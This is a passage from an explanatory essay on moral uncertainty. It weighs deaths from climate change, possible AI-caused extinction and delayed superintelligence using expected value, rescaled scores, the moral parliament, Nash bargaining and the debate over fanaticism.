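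Yet the figure of 10¹⁶ future lives is also a forecast. If there were 25 billion future people, in line with the low-fertility calculation that Thorstad cites, a 1 per cent risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of about 330 million lives, fewer than the 620 million lost to the delay. So a person who counts every future life equally can still rank delay as the greater loss if they expect few future lives.

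The table also counts every death as one unit, which obscures some choices. Many of the people whom climate change would kill by 2100 are not born yet. A strict holder of the person-affecting view might exclude victims whose existence depends on what people do now. If that removed half of the victims, climate change would account for 50 million deaths and rank below extinction in the last row.

Counting years of life can also change the order. Suppose that extinction would take an average of 40 years from each person, and that climate change would take 30 from each of its victims, many of whom would be old. Extinction would then account for about 3.3 billion lost years in the last row, and climate change for 3 billion. The years lost to the delay depend almost entirely on how long people would live with superintelligence, because everyone it saves would still die eventually.

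A count of deaths treats a man who dies of old age the same as a child who starves because other people burned coal. It leaves out survivors' suffering, the loss of other species, and whether anyone agreed to the risk. A lasting tyranny that kills nobody would not appear in the table. The table is also not a priority ranking, because it does not include how much of each loss people could prevent.

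### Choosing between values

Many people aren't sure whether the absence of future lives is a loss. Suppose Maria accepts the original figures, including the 5 per cent risk and the 620 million deaths, but is unsure whether to count future lives. She has enough money to cut any one of the three losses by the same small fraction.

If she followed only the view she finds most plausible, and was 51 per cent confident that only deaths count, she would ignore the other view completely, however much would be at stake if it were true.

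In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a method closer to the one people use for uncertain facts. Under this method, Maria multiplies the value each view gives an option by her confidence in that view, adds the results and chooses the option with the highest total. Suppose she is 99.9 per cent confident that only deaths count. The remaining 0.1 per cent adds an expected 500 billion lives to the value of preventing extinction, which gives that option by far the highest total. She would put delay first only if her confidence that future lives count was below about 1 in 2.4 million.

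The objection is that huge numbers outweigh everything else. Maria would in effect have to act on a view that she almost completely rejects, only because it involves larger quantities.

One answer is that the quantities are not comparable, because a unit of value on one moral view need not equal a unit on another, just as one mark on a test out of 100 is not worth the same as one mark on a test out of 10. Maria could put both views on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the smallest of the three losses and 1 the largest. On the view that counts only deaths, climate change scores 0, extinction 0.6 and the delay 1. On the view that counts future lives, extinction scores 1 and the others are close to 0. With these scores, extinction ranks as the worst loss only if she is more than about 29 per cent confident that future lives count.

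The threshold has moved from 1 in 2.4 million to almost 1 in 3, although neither the facts nor the two moral views have changed. MacAskill and Ord, with Owen Cotton-Barratt, have argued for a more careful method that gives each view's scores the same spread. All such methods have a similar weakness. If a view holds that far more than usual is at stake in a choice, rescaling the scores for that choice removes this information.

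In 2009 Bostrom suggested a *moral parliament*, an idea he had developed with Ord. Maria imagines a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. To stop a view with 51 per cent of the seats from deciding everything, they bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. This gives even a small group of delegates votes to trade. Delegates who care almost only about extinction could support spending on clinics or clean energy in return for stricter safety tests.

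A simple case shows why large numbers have less power here. Suppose that half of the delegates want money only for faster AI, 30 per cent want it only for the climate and 20 per cent want it only for preventing extinction. A standard formula from bargaining theory, Nash's, chooses the division that maximises the product of the groups' gains, with each gain raised to the power of that group's share of the seats:

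*a*^0.5 × *b*^0.3 × *c*^0.2,

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the shares of the money and add up to 1. The answer is to divide the money in the same proportions as the seats. If the last group decides that a trillion times as many lives are at stake, this multiplies the product by a constant for every possible division, so the best division stays the same.

Real delegates would also have to deal with projects that cancel each other out. Paying one organisation to speed up AI and another to slow it down could waste the money. The parliament might do better to fund research that makes AI safer without delaying it, which delegates for both present and future people could accept.

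Nobody has settled exactly how the delegates should bargain. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt examined a version of this bargaining in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. They found it somewhat less likely to let an improbable view with enormous stakes dominate the decision, but they tentatively preferred weighting each view by one's confidence in it. Maria would also need to decide which views get seats and what happens if the delegates fail to agree.

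Some philosophers think that a large enough number of lives should outweigh even a tiny probability of saving them. Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that rejecting this view is worse than accepting it. Suppose someone would always accept a slightly smaller chance of success in return for saving vastly more lives. After enough such steps, she prefers a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number of people to the certainty of saving one. To avoid this, she has to refuse at some step and say that no number of extra lives could make up for a slight fall in probability.

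Maria wouldn't have a clear answer if she let the largest possible stakes decide. Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ simulated people in one group of galaxies is far larger than 10¹⁶, but a small chance that most of them would suffer could make the future worse than nothing. Her donation would then depend on whether she thinks happiness or misery is slightly more likely among beings who may never exist.
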